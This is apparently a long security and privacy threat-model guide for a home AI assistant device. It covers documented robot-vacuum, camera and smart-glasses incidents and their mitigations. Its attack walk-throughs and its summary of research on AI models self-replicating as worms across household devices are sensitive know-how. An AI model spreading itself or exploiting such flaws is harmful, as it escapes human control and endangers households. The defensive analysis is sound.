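1. The attacker obtains a list of email addresses and passwords that leaked from some other company.
2. A program tries each pair at the account service (P4) through F13.
3. One owner used the same password for both companies, so P4 accepts the login.
4. The attacker opens the live view, or sends an unlock command that travels through F10 and F11 to the door.

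The device and the cloud service are both working as designed in this attack. The maker can slow step 2 by limiting login attempts and refusing passwords that appear in known leaks. The UK has banned default passwords on smart devices since April 2024 (Malwarebytes, *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*, 2026). The ban makes guessing harder but doesn't protect owners who reuse a password they chose themselves.

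Multi-factor login is the main mitigation, because it requires a second proof, so a leaked password alone is not enough to log in. In a common version, the owner's phone and the vendor cloud share a secret, and each computes a six-digit code from that secret and the current time. An attacker can still use a fake login page to collect both the password and the code, then log in before the code expires. Passkeys prevent this. The phone uses a private key to sign a random challenge together with the address of the site that requested it, so the real site rejects a signature made for the fake address.

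A second proof only works if the server checks it. In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities and used them to shout slurs through their speakers and chase pets. According to Malwarebytes, only the phone app checked the PIN that should have protected the robots, not the server or the robot itself. An attacker can skip that check by writing a different app. A reviewer can test for this flaw by sending the same request to the server without the official app.

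Multi-factor login does not prevent every takeover. Malware on the owner's phone can steal the token that keeps the app logged in, and an attacker may persuade the maker's support staff to reset the account. Multi-factor login also does little against a partner who knows the phone's passcode, a threat that belongs under B1. Requests to confirm an unlock command should go only to a phone that the owner enrolled while standing next to the unit, to keep an attacker who gets past the login from confirming the command.

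### A2: a flaw within reach of the home

Suppose the example device, like many products, receives the home's Wi-Fi name and password over Bluetooth during set-up. The attack path is then short:

1. The attacker parks outside, within Bluetooth range.
2. The attacker's laptop connects to the set-up service on the unit (P2) and sends a piece of code where the Wi-Fi name should be.
3. The set-up program pastes the name into a system command, and the unit runs the code with full privileges.
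4. The attacker's code reads the camera and microphones, sends radio commands to the lock through F11 and blocks future updates.

IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a flaw that researchers found in the Bluetooth set-up of four robot models, two of them humanoid, made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robots encrypted their set-up messages, but they all used the same built-in keys, which one of the researchers, Andreas Makris, had published that July. An attacker could pass as an authorised user just by encrypting the word "unitree" with those keys. The robot then ran any code the attacker put in the Wi-Fi fields.

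Because each robot also has a Bluetooth radio, one infected robot could find and infect others nearby on its own. Makris and Kevin Finisterre inferred this from the flaw, and demonstrated a harmless version of the attack that rebooted the robot. They contacted Unitree in May 2025 and went public on 20 September, after the company stopped replying. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

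The maker can completely fix the programming error in step 3 the same way as SQL injection, by ensuring that the set-up program passes the Wi-Fi name as a value, never as part of a command. The maker should also give the set-up program few privileges, so that a different mistake in it doesn't expose the camera and the lock.

Closing ports is a broader measure. A port is a numbered channel on which a program waits for network connections, so each open port gives an attacker a program to probe. The example device opens its own connection to the vendor cloud and needs no incoming connections from the home network, so the maker can close every network port, including those that engineers used for debugging. Bluetooth set-up can stay off until someone presses a button on the unit, then turn off again after a few minutes. Each unit should have its own set-up secret, perhaps printed on the base,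 so that taking one unit apart doesn't reveal the secrets of the others.

These measures don't protect the device during the short set-up window or against any flaws in its Wi-Fi and Bluetooth software, which has to process radio signals before it can authenticate the sender. Owners can put the device on a separate guest network so that an infected television can't reach it. This doesn't stop an attacker with a laptop outside, so Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, a robot security specialist whom IEEE Spectrum interviewed, recommended disabling Bluetooth as well as using an isolated network.

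### A3: the vendor cloud obeys the wrong customer

The wording of A3 suggests an intruder deep inside the maker's servers. But an attacker can also control what those servers do with other people's units by using an ordinary customer's credential, if the servers accept it for every unit. On the example device:

1. The attacker buys a unit and extracts the secret key it uses to prove its identity.
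2. The attacker's program connects to the relay (P4) with that key, and P4 correctly recognises a genuine unit.
3. The program asks for messages from all units, or addresses a command to someone else's.
4. P4 checks no ownership records and passes the command through F10 into another home.

#### The DJI Romo

In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer a new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. This required a program that could communicate with DJI's servers, so Azdoufal extracted the robot's token. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, the token was meant to prove that Azdoufal owned that one robot, but the servers accepted it for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

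The robots used MQTT, a messaging system in which devices publish messages under named topics. A central server, the broker, forwards each message to every client subscribed to its topic. A client can also subscribe with a wildcard, a symbol that stands for all topics. This is safe only if the broker limits which topics each client may read and write. DJI's broker checked that a client had a valid token, then let it read other customers' topics.

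The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* distinguishes what its reporter, Sean Hollister, saw from what Azdoufal described. In a live demonstration on 10 February, Azdoufal's laptop catalogued 6,700 DJI devices in nine minutes and collected more than 100,000 messages. Every three seconds, each robot sent its serial number, the rooms it was cleaning, the obstacles it had encountered and other details. Using only the 14-digit serial number of a colleague's robot in another country, Azdoufal could tell that it was cleaning the living room with 80 per cent of its battery left, and produced an accurate floor plan of the home. Azdoufal could reach more than 10,000 devices in total, including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers.

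Azdoufal said it had also been possible to drive other people's robots and to watch and listen through them, and that a friend had helped test this. Hollister could not see this because DJI had blocked it before the demonstration. Azdoufal did open the video feed of the robot at home without entering its security PIN. DJI conceded that the flaw had created a "theoretical potential" for strangers to watch live video, but said that actual cases were extremely rare and that nearly all the activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices.

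DJI said it had found the problem itself in late January, which Azdoufal doubts. It released a first patch on 8 February, but the patch did not reach all its servers. About half an hour before the demonstration, a spokesperson told The Verge that DJI had resolved the issue the previous week. A second update on 10 February covered the remaining servers, and by the next morning Azdoufal's program could not reach any robots. DJI made the repair in the cloud, so owners had nothing to install. According to Azdoufal, other flaws remained, including the PIN bypass.

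DJI also stressed that its robots had always encrypted their traffic with TLS, the standard protection for web connections. Azdoufal had said the messages were readable in plain text. Both statements can be true, because TLS protects a message on its way to the broker, which then decrypts it and forwards it to subscribers. Encryption prevented eavesdropping on the connection, but a customer with access to the broker could still read the messages.

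#### The same mistake at SharkNinja and Yarbo

In July 2026, a researcher who uses the name tokay0 published a similar flaw in robot vacuums made by the US company SharkNinja under its Shark brand. Each vacuum uses a certificate to prove its identity to Amazon's cloud, and receives commands through a channel that Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares to a private inbox. SharkNinja's rules let anyone with one vacuum's certificate send commands to other vacuums in the same Amazon region. The researcher needed physical access to one vacuum to extract its certificate, but could do the rest over the internet.

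The consequences were worse than with the Romo. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that a program on the vacuum took text from one field of its inbox and ran it as a system command with full privileges, so an attacker could install software and read the home's Wi-Fi password as well as watch the camera. In 24 hours, the researcher tokay0 counted 1,517,605 serial numbers in one region, and 673,816 of those devices answered a probe for the command feature. Those figures indicate how many vacuums might have been exposed, but tokay0 took control only of vacuums bought for the purpose.

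According to tokay0, SharkNinja received the report on 1 March and missed its own 10 July target for a fix. The flaw now appears to be fixed. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) dates the patch to 20 July, and SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware a day later that it had "completely addressed" the problem. After DJI's premature announcement, a reviewer would want an outsider to repeat the original test.

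Yarbo, which makes robots for garden work, had the same problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that Yarbo's cloud accepted both a shared login built into the app and individual user logins. Either login let its holder read messages from every Yarbo robot in the world and send commands to any of them. Sending a command required only the robot's serial number, which its messages revealed. The case is especially useful for judging mitigations because giving each user a separate login did not limit which robots they could access.

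#### Separate identities and ownership checks

The first mitigation for A3 is to give each unit its own identity. The maker generates a different key for every unit at the factory and stores it, if possible, in a chip that uses the key without releasing it. The cloud can then block one stolen key without cutting off other units. But the Yarbo and Shark cases show that separate identities achieve little without the second mitigation, an ownership check on every request. The cloud must look up which accounts are linked to the target unit and refuse all others. For messages, the rule can be as simple as allowing unit 4711 to read and write only topics that begin with its own number, with no wildcards. Because anyone may know a unit's serial number, the cloud should never accept it as proof of ownership.

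A reviewer can test the check with two units registered to separate accounts. Using the first unit's key, the reviewer tries to read the second unit's messages, subscribe to everything and send the second unit a harmless command. All three attempts should fail on every server in every region, because DJI's first patch worked only on some of its servers. The test is worth running even on a certified product. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, published after the repair, lists three security certifications that the Romo already holds, including one to ETSI's general standard for consumer devices.

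An ownership check doesn't stop an attacker who has the owner's credential, or an intruder who controls enough of P4 to change the ownership records. Against that intruder, the unit needs limits that the cloud can't override. It should accept only a short list of commands, such as "take a picture" or "lock the door", and have no function like Shark's that runs arbitrary text. The intruder could still unlock doors, but couldn't install software that stays on the unit after the maker cleans up its servers.

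#### Tampered updates

The update service is the other part of A3. An intruder there could replace the next software update with an altered one, and F14 would deliver it to every unit. Signed updates are the defence. The maker computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a private key that it keeps off the update servers. Each unit has the matching public key and installs a file only if the following is true:

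verify(public key, hash(update), signature) = true

A device that checks the signatures on its updates will reject an intruder's file, because the intruder can't produce a valid signature for it. Some products have shipped without this check. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, lists seven Ecovacs models or series that downloaded code without verifying its integrity and relied on a built-in cryptographic key. An attacker could send them malicious updates until Ecovacs issued corrected versions.

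A signature shows that the maker approved the file, not that it is safe. An attacker who steals the signing key, or inserts code into the product before the maker signs it, gets past the check on every unit. An attacker can also send an old update with a genuine signature and a known flaw, so the unit should store the highest version number it has installed and refuse anything lower. F14 also carries settings, and if the maker signs only software, an intruder could still switch on the "away" mode that uploads clips of movement. Signing would not have helped with the Shark flaw, because the commands did not arrive as an update.

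### A4: a unit altered before it reaches the owner

In A4, the attacker handles the unit before the owner does, or while the owner is out:

1. Someone at a factory, warehouse or resale shop installs an extra program among the unit's system files.
2. The owner buys the unit, connects it to Wi-Fi and sees it work normally.
3. The extra program contacts the attacker, who can now run code inside the home.
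4. A factory reset doesn't help, because it restores the same altered system files.

BadBox 2.0 is the main large-scale example of this path. The FBI warned in June 2025 that criminals had infected cheap TV boxes, projectors, digital picture frames and similar products, most of them made in China. Some had the malware before sale, and others picked it up from apps required during set-up. A month later, Google sued the alleged operators and said more than ten million devices were infected. The operators mostly made money from advertising fraud and from renting out victims' internet connections, which made other criminals' traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. The case is strong evidence that pre-installed malware can reach millions of homes, but it does much less to show that anyone uses such malware to watch people.

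Secure boot is the main mitigation. When the unit starts, a small program in read-only memory checks the maker's signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the operating system, which checks the applications. If the extra program from step 1 has changed any file in the chain, a signature check fails and the unit either does not start or restores a clean copy.

Secure boot doesn't stop malware that gets into the software during production, before the maker signs it, because every check still succeeds. The maker therefore needs to compare the software on units from the production line, and on some from shops, with a copy that it built itself. A buyer of an unknown brand can't make this comparison, and the maker may be partly responsible for the malware.

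Signatures also do not remove flaws from the programs they cover. Rapid7, a security company, analysed an indoor Wi-Fi camera for a 2024 hacking contest and found a way around its login. It then used a memory error in the camera's software to run commands with full privileges, and with that access bypassed the camera's code signing. A reviewer who reads "secure boot: yes" in a threat table should ask what happens when a program that passed the check has a flaw.

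An attacker with physical access can also use the debugging contacts found on many circuit boards. tokay0 obtained the Shark certificate through a debug console. The maker should disable debug access before shipping. Someone with enough time and equipment may still extract a key, so the ownership check has to ensure that one unit's key opens only that unit. At resale, the seller should be able to remove the unit from their account, and a reset should erase recordings, memories and Wi-Fi passwords.

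### How AI lowers the skill an attacker needs

According to Malwarebytes, Azdoufal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to take apart DJI's phone app, work out how it communicated with the servers, extract the token and build the new program. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, concludes that such tools make it significantly easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit flaws. The case supports this only in part, because Azdoufal works in technology, nobody measured how long the job would have taken without the assistant, and the missing check was there for any curious customer to find. The assistant mainly did the tedious work that had kept most customers from looking.

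AI can also gather what other attackers have already worked out. *TP-Link Tapo C200* (2025), a researcher's account of analysing a home camera, describes using the chatbot Grok to search hundreds of web pages for a way to decrypt the camera's software. The search led to an existing tool that used keys TP-Link had published with its open-source code. A maker should therefore assume that an attacker can read its app, its protocol and the software on the device, and should no longer treat obscurity as a mitigation.

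Makers also have to handle more vulnerability reports. Under its bug bounty rules, DJI rejects reports generated solely by AI and requires researchers to validate each finding by hand. This saves staff time, but a company that sorts reports by how they were written could miss a real flaw. Makers can use the two-account test to quickly check any report about A3, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

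In those examples, a person directed the AI. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether a model could spread across cheap household devices by itself. It would spread as a worm, software that copies itself from one computer to the next. The worm would carry the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and run the model on the devices it broke into. Ordinary malware fails on a device its programmer did not foresee, but a model could work out how to use it. In one test, a model with 9 billion weights got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

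Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger model, managed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that in one of these tests GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices on a closed network in four of five trials. The devices' debug port required no login, so the researchers treated the result as an upper limit. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, with small self-spreading models possible soon afterwards.

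Such a worm would be slow. Anthropic's team ran a model with 26 billion weights across 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 500-token plan takes about 21 minutes. Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of infected devices would take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about a thousand in a month. Defenders would have no central server to shut down.

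The example device's unit would be a poor host for a worm, because its own programs need little memory and its language model runs in the cloud. For comparison, Saxton put a model with 1 billion weights on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, and the model file alone took up 768 megabytes. The model issued a command to switch on a garage light that did not exist, although its instructions limited it to three other devices. A worm running on a TV box elsewhere in the house could still attack the unit over the home network. It would take the same path as A2, and a closed port would stop it as it would a human attacker.

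## Unauthorised sensor access: how recordings reach the wrong people

An ownership check would have kept strangers out of the DJI Romo's camera feeds, but it would not stop a viewer who has a genuine account. In threats B1 to B4, recordings can reach a former partner, a contractor, another customer or the vendor cloud without anyone taking over the unit. In some cases the system's rules wrongly allow the access, and in others an ordinary fault sends a clip to the wrong place. A reviewer has to find out who can receive each stream of recordings and whether everyone recorded agreed to that.

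### B1: a viewer with a valid account

On the example device, the path needs no technical skill:

1. A couple sets up the unit together, and both phones stay logged in to the same account.
2. They separate and one of them moves out, but nobody logs that person's phone out.
3. The former partner opens the live view. The account service (P4) receives a valid login through F13.
4. The unit turns on its light and sends frames through F2, and P4 relays them to the phone.

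The credential is valid, and the account belongs to the unit and is allowed to use the live view. The system has no record that one of the two people no longer consents to the other's access. Multi-factor login doesn't help, because the phone passed that check months ago.

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, describes two incidents close to this path. In May 2018, a Ring employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about the customer's recordings. A whistleblower told Ring that another employee had supplied cameras to many people between March 2018 and September 2019 and watched their videos without their knowledge. The complaint does not specify whether he used his staff access or a login he had kept for the cameras. Someone outside the company could also keep a login to a camera they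 gave as a present. These incidents, and the accounts domestic workers gave He and colleagues of their employers, show that B1 happens, but not how often.

The first mitigation is to give each person a separate account and to keep a list of every account and logged-in phone, showing when each last opened the live view. If the list appears only in the administrator's app, someone the administrator is watching cannot see it. The example device could read the list aloud to anyone in the room who asks who can watch. Changing the password should log out every phone, and opening the live view should sound a chime as well as turn on the light.

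ETSI's draft requires that an authorised person can revoke any permission they have granted; for example, an administrator can remove another user's rights. This assumes the administrator is the person who needs protection. If a former partner is the administrator, the person still living in the home needs a button on the device that unlinks all accounts. A burglar could press it too, but would not get the recordings if the reset also erased them.

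### B2: the maker's staff and contractors

Ring's early years are the best-documented case of B2. According to the FTC, until September 2017 every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine had full access to every customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. Ring stored the videos unencrypted, and until July 2017 staff could download and share them without any technical restriction. Between June and August that year, one employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, often for an hour or more a day. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and "Spy Cam". When a colleague reported him, her supervisor first told her it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts.

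Ring then tightened access in stages. From September 2017, customer service agents needed the customer's consent, but many engineers and contractors kept full access. In January 2018, another employee found a colleague's camera by searching for her email address and watched her stored videos. Engineers needed a business reason for access from February 2018, and most staff needed the customer's consent from February 2019. The FTC published a proposed settlement with the complaint, so no trial tested these allegations. According to EPIC's *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for “Egregious Violations of Users’ Privacy”* (2023), a notice from a US privacy group, the order required Ring to pay $5.8 million and delete data, models and algorithms derived from unlawfully reviewed videos.

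Ring was able to review part of the first employee's activity after the report, so at least some records existed, but nobody had been checking them. A useful access log therefore records the employee, the clip and the support request that justified opening it, and a program raises an alert when there is no such request. This rule would have flagged the employee at his first video. The owner should also be able to see the log, because they know whether they asked for help.

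An access log is much less useful when people are employed to watch the recordings. In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published interviews with workers in Kenya who labelled footage from Meta's glasses to train its AI. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker said (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Another described a man who left his glasses on a bedside table before his wife came in and changed her clothes, Futurism reports. Meta ended its contract with the workers' employer, the outsourcing company Sama, less than two months after the investigation appeared (Ars Technica, *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex*, 2026), but ending a contract doesn't by itself end human review.

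A lawsuit filed in California in March accuses Meta of promising glasses "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors. The complaint alleges that some workers could still see identifiable faces despite Meta's filtering. Meta disputes the lawsuit's accusation. In *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026), a Meta spokesperson says that the company may review data from people who use Meta AI, as many other companies do, and that it filters the data to help remove identifying information. No court has ruled on the allegations.

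The case shows why a team should not count only the company's permission when it applies the words "without permission" in B2. The reviewers in Kenya had their employer's permission, and the wearer may have accepted terms that allowed review, but the woman in the bedroom had not agreed to anything. A team that counts only the company's permission will mark B2 as solved once staff access is under control, and miss the review programme. For the example device, the safest default is that no person reviews recordings unless the owner submits a specific clip after watching or listening to it.

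### B3: clips delivered to the wrong customer

On 16 February 2024, an outage at Amazon's cloud service disconnected cameras made by Wyze, a US company. As the cameras came back online, some customers saw pictures from other people's homes. Wyze's *Update on Investigation of 2/16/24 Security Issue* reports that about 13,000 users received thumbnails from cameras that weren't theirs, and 1,504 tapped on them. Most taps only enlarged the picture, but some could have opened a video. Wyze had at first counted only 14 affected people, according to GeekWire.

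The fault lay in a cache, a store of recent answers that saves a server from looking them up again. A request for clips normally goes through these steps:

1. The app asks for the latest clips on the user's account.
2. The cache supplies the list of cameras that belong to that account.
3. The server fetches the clips from those cameras and sends them to the app.

All the cameras were reconnecting at once, and under that load a newly added third-party caching library mixed up the device and user numbers. Step 2 then connected some accounts to the wrong cameras, and step 3 ran as usual. The customers had logged in properly and had not attacked the system.

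9to5Google reports that Wyze added a layer of verification before users reach event videos. A reviewer should find out which data this check uses, because it will repeat the mistake if it reads from the same cache. On the example device, just before delivering a clip, P4 should compare the clip's owner, as listed in the main ownership records, with the logged-in account, and send nothing if those records are unavailable. The maker should also test for this failure by reconnecting thousands of simulated units at once and checking that test accounts receive only their own clips.

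Encryption can limit the damage when the check fails. If the unit encrypts live video with a key that only the household's phones hold, a stranger who receives the wrong stream can't watch it. The example device can do this for the live view because no cloud model processes those frames. It can't do so when the owner asks about a picture of a letter, because the cloud model needs to read the letter.

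### B4: recording that nobody asked for

In a false wake-up, a device mistakes another phrase for its wake word. A second detector in the cloud may reject the clip, but by then private speech has left the home.

The most recent measurements are from the data protection authority of Hamburg, Germany, which took apart first-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses and published its report in September. According to PPC Land (2026), false activations were rare and occurred only with words that sound like the wake phrase, such as "metamorphosis". The glasses usually detected the error and stopped recording. They also responded almost exclusively to the wearer, which the investigators attributed to the arrangement of the five microphones. That result doesn't apply to the example device, a tabletop assistant, because its owner may be across the room, about as far from it as the television is.

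A maker can measure its own rate by playing recorded conversation and television near the unit and counting uploads. Finding none is less reassuring than it sounds. If false wake-ups occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of hearing none in T hours is

P(none) = e^(−λT)

If a unit wakes falsely at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of no false wakes in T hours falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3/T. A 72-hour test with no false wakes is therefore compatible with a rate of 3/72 per hour, or one a day. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a unit wakes falsely less than once a month, the maker needs about 90 days of sound without a false wake. The maker can collect this in a day by testing 90 units on different recordings.

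Besides raising the detector's threshold, a maker can have the assistant check whether the speaker was addressing it. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate problem from deciding when an utterance has ended. The check has to run on the device to prevent an upload. If it runs in the cloud, it can only shorten the time the maker keeps the clip.

### Recording lights

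The light may be the only sign to people in the room that a false wake-up has happened or that somebody has opened the live view. There are two basic ways to build it.

In a hardware design, the same supply line powers the image sensor and the indicator light, so no program, including an attacker's, can run the camera with the light off. In a software design, separate instructions start the camera and turn on the light, so a bug or an intruder can skip the second one, but the maker can improve the behaviour later with an update.

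Meta's glasses show how much work a software safeguard can need. They refuse to record if something covers the light, and owners found several ways around this:

- Removing the light. In October 2025, 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* described a hobbyist who sold this as a service. The journalist Joanna Stern later found advertisements for such services in 30 US states, according to BGR's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have A Huge Privacy Problem, Thanks To Modders*. The software noticed tape over the light but not a light that someone had drilled out, as Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update* explains. An update in July 2026 made the camera shut off in that case too.
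- Covering the light after recording began. The glasses checked only at the start of a video. Meta began to release a fix in August, according to Schenck (2026), in *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole*. An independent test reported in TechRadar's *‘Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight’* found that the fix works.
- Using a selective cover. The Hamburg investigators found stickers and paint that blocked the outgoing light but let enough daylight in to satisfy the sensor that checks for a cover.

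A hardware light does not automatically solve these problems. If the light and the camera are wired in parallel, the camera keeps working after someone removes the light. A small circuit can measure the current through the light and cut the camera's power when that current stops. This circuit also fails if someone paints over the light, because a painted light draws the same current as a clean one.

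A working light may also go unnoticed. The Hamburg authority found the light on the glasses essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, and useful only to people who stood close and looked straight at the frame. On the second-generation glasses, the light stays off while the wearer talks to Meta AI about the surroundings, PPC Land reports. In a survey of 525 wearers and bystanders, 41.3 per cent of the bystanders and 35.3 per cent of the wearers considered the light sufficient (virtual.reality.news). A light on a tabletop unit is easier to notice, because the unit stays indoors and the light can be large and visible from every side.

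The example device's movement detector, however, needs the camera to run all the time, so a light on the camera's supply line would never go out, and the household would soon ignore it. The maker could use a cheap infrared sensor to detect movement and leave the camera without power until the device needs a picture. The light would then come on only when the camera was in use.

The microphones can't sleep in the same way, because the detector needs continuous sound to recognise the wake word. A separate small chip could hold the two-second buffer, run the detector and pass sound to the main processor only while the chip is powering the light. An attacker who controlled the main processor could then get sound only with the light on. The extra chip costs money and makes the detector harder to improve, so the maker has to weigh these drawbacks against the chance of A2.

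Indicator lights may become harder to interpret as products change from recording on request to sensing continuously. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, describes a Financial Times report on prototype glasses that would collect sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds. Executives had discussed leaving the light off while the glasses did this, under a plan in which neither Meta nor the wearer would have access to the raw audio and photos. The glasses would still answer questions about what they had seen and heard, so a wearer could retrieve a bystander's words without having a recording of them.

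### Switches that cut the microphone

A software mute button leaves the microphones producing a signal, which a program discards. A hardware mute switch cuts the microphones' power or signal line, so no program can read a signal from them. The example device has a hardware switch. A reviewer can check it by muting the device and running a test program that reads the microphones directly. The program should receive no speech, even when someone shouts beside the device.

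A guest, a cleaner or a partner without an account can also use the switch and see that it has worked, which no setting in the app allows. But the switch is inconvenient because a muted assistant can't detect its wake word. A household that wants hands-free help will therefore leave the microphones on most of the time, including during the conversations that B4 puts at risk.

### Clause 5.7 of the ETSI draft

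ETSI's July 2026 draft puts its rules on confidentiality in clause 5.7, which has seven requirements:

| Clause | Requirement | On the example device |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7.1 | Protect stored confidential data, more strongly for sensitive data and less controlled surroundings | Encrypt any clips, keys and Wi-Fi passwords stored on the unit |
| 5.7.2 | Protect confidential data in transit, at the enhanced level on public networks | Encrypt the traffic on F2 and F13 |
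| 5.7.3 | Show on the hardware, in real time, when captured data goes beyond event detection | Turn on the light for requests, live view and "away" clips |
| 5.7.4 | Do the same in software that has a human interface | Show a sign in the phone app if the app listens for a wake word |
| 5.7.5 | Where software has no human interface, provide the signal to other programs | Does not apply |
| 5.7.6 | Provide a way to stop audio or video capture | The switch and lens cover |
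| 5.7.7 | Make a physical control on the hardware the only way to allow capture again | The app may mute the microphones but not unmute them |

Clause 5.7.3 would help against B1 by making a former partner's use of the live view visible in the room, but the wording leaves a lot to the maker. Clause 5.7 itself sets no brightness, angle or distance for a light and does not require a hardware connection between the light and the sensor. The signal is for "the user", with no mention of guests. The three indicator rules also apply only to products that continuously capture sound or video to detect events, so they seem to exclude a camera that stays off until an app command starts it.

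Similarly, a button that the unit's software reads would appear to satisfy clause 5.7.7, although an intruder running code on the unit could make the software ignore it. A maker that also wants protection against A2 needs the switch that breaks the line. The storage rule requires no protection, even for the most sensitive data, in surroundings that count as fully controlled. This gap matters in a shared home, because a partner who removes the memory chip may be one of the people who control those surroundings.

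### People who never accepted any terms

A dinner guest can be recorded without having accepted the maker's terms, which the owner accepts at set-up. On 31 August 2026, the lawyers suing Meta extended their case to people who appeared in recordings but had never bought the glasses. According to Hong, they argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to a recording hasn't agreed to let strangers inspect it or a company collect it for AI.

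The Hamburg authority reached a similar conclusion under European data protection law. That law exempts purely personal or household activity, but the authority read the exemption narrowly and considered someone wearing the glasses on a train closer to a body camera operator than to someone filming a birthday party. The wearer then needs their own legal basis for recording. Consent requires clear information before recording starts, which a dim light doesn't provide. The wearer could instead claim a legitimate interest that outweighs the bystander's, but this will usually fail because the bystander can't tell what is happening. The authority accepted that a blind or partially sighted wearer may have a stronger case, which must be judged individually.

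The household exemption may protect the owner of a tabletop assistant better, because a kitchen is much more private than a train. But the authority also held that the exemption ends once the maker uses the recordings to train its models, since they then serve a company's purpose outside the household. That reasoning would also apply to a guest's voice in a kitchen. This is one regulator's view, and MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) likewise attributes it only to the Hamburg authority.

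A maker can reduce what it collects about bystanders before consent becomes an issue. When the owner holds up a letter, the device can find the edges of the paper and send only that part of the frame, so that a guest on the sofa isn't included in the upload. The maker can also keep training off by default and let bystanders request deletion without an account, perhaps by giving the date, the time and the address of the home, though it would then have to verify that the person asking was there.

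### What remains after the audio is gone

Deleting a recording doesn't delete what the system has already derived from it. Suppose the vendor cloud erases all audio after a day but keeps the transcripts. Requests to lock the door at ten past eight every weekday show when the house is empty. A reminder about tablets points to an illness, and a new name in the requests may show that someone has moved in. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, call this inference amplification, meaning that the system produces a sensitive fact that no single source stated. They argue that makers should treat summaries, inferred facts and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or image) as private data in their own right, not as harmless by-products.

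Meta's app shows how hard it can be for an owner to delete data. The Hamburg investigators found that deleting the chat history left the same queries in a separate voice activity log, under another menu. When an owner withdrew consent to store voice recordings, the app stopped storing new ones but did not delete the old ones. The app's database also contained empty tables for faces and groups of faces. The investigators found no active face recognition, but researchers had reported in June that they could trigger such a feature, and Meta then changed the software. A maker that had kept old pictures could use a new face recognition feature on guests who visited years earlier.

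Retention time determines how much is available to a curious employee or a misdirected server. If a household makes r requests a day and the maker keeps each one for T days, the store settles at

N = r × T

At 30 requests a day, a 30-day retention limit leaves 900 clips exposed at any moment, while a store that the maker never empties reaches nearly 33,000 after three years. The limit has to cover transcripts, memories and backups as well as audio. The simplest way to do this is to give each request a number and attach it to everything derived from that request, so that the system can find and delete all the copies together. A clip used for training can't simply be removed from the finished model, so the owner has to decide before the upload whether to allow that use.

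Clause 5.9 of ETSI's draft covers both recordings and the data derived from them. It requires the maker to explain in plain language when the product captures, transmits and stores sound and video, when it transmits and stores derived data, and how long it keeps what it stores. A reviewer can test that explanation by saying an invented word to the assistant, deleting the request in the app, then asking the maker for a full export of the account's data and searching it for the word. Asking the assistant about the word a week later also checks whether it is still in long-term memory.

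### Why local processing is not enough

Running the speech recogniser and the language model on the device would remove most of the recordings that B2 and B3 depend on, because contractors cannot open a clip that never leaves the device, and a faulty cache cannot deliver it to a stranger. This is probably the largest single reduction in risk available to a manufacturer, but it requires a more expensive device and a smaller model.

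Chung and Badhe, who both work at Google, accept that benefit but argue that local processing determines only where the computation happens, not which data the assistant combines, what it keeps, what its actions disclose or what the next update will change. If the example device ran its model and stored its long-term memory locally, a former partner with a login could still ask what the household had been doing. A recording from a false wake-up would stay in the house but might end up in the device's memory. Because the assistant also sends messages, it could include a private remark in a message to someone else. Recordings would still leave the home if the device passed hard requests to a server or attached snippets of speech to its error reports.

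Chung and Badhe used public documentation to score four products from 0 to 3 on several kinds of control: Apple's local models, its private cloud service, Google's local model for Android and Microsoft's Recall, which saves and indexes snapshots of a computer's screen. All four reached only level 1 both for limiting the data a task can use and for keeping information from different parts of a person's life apart. Level 1 means broad permissions or policies without limits for each task. The study did not test running products, so a low score may reflect incomplete documentation of a good control.

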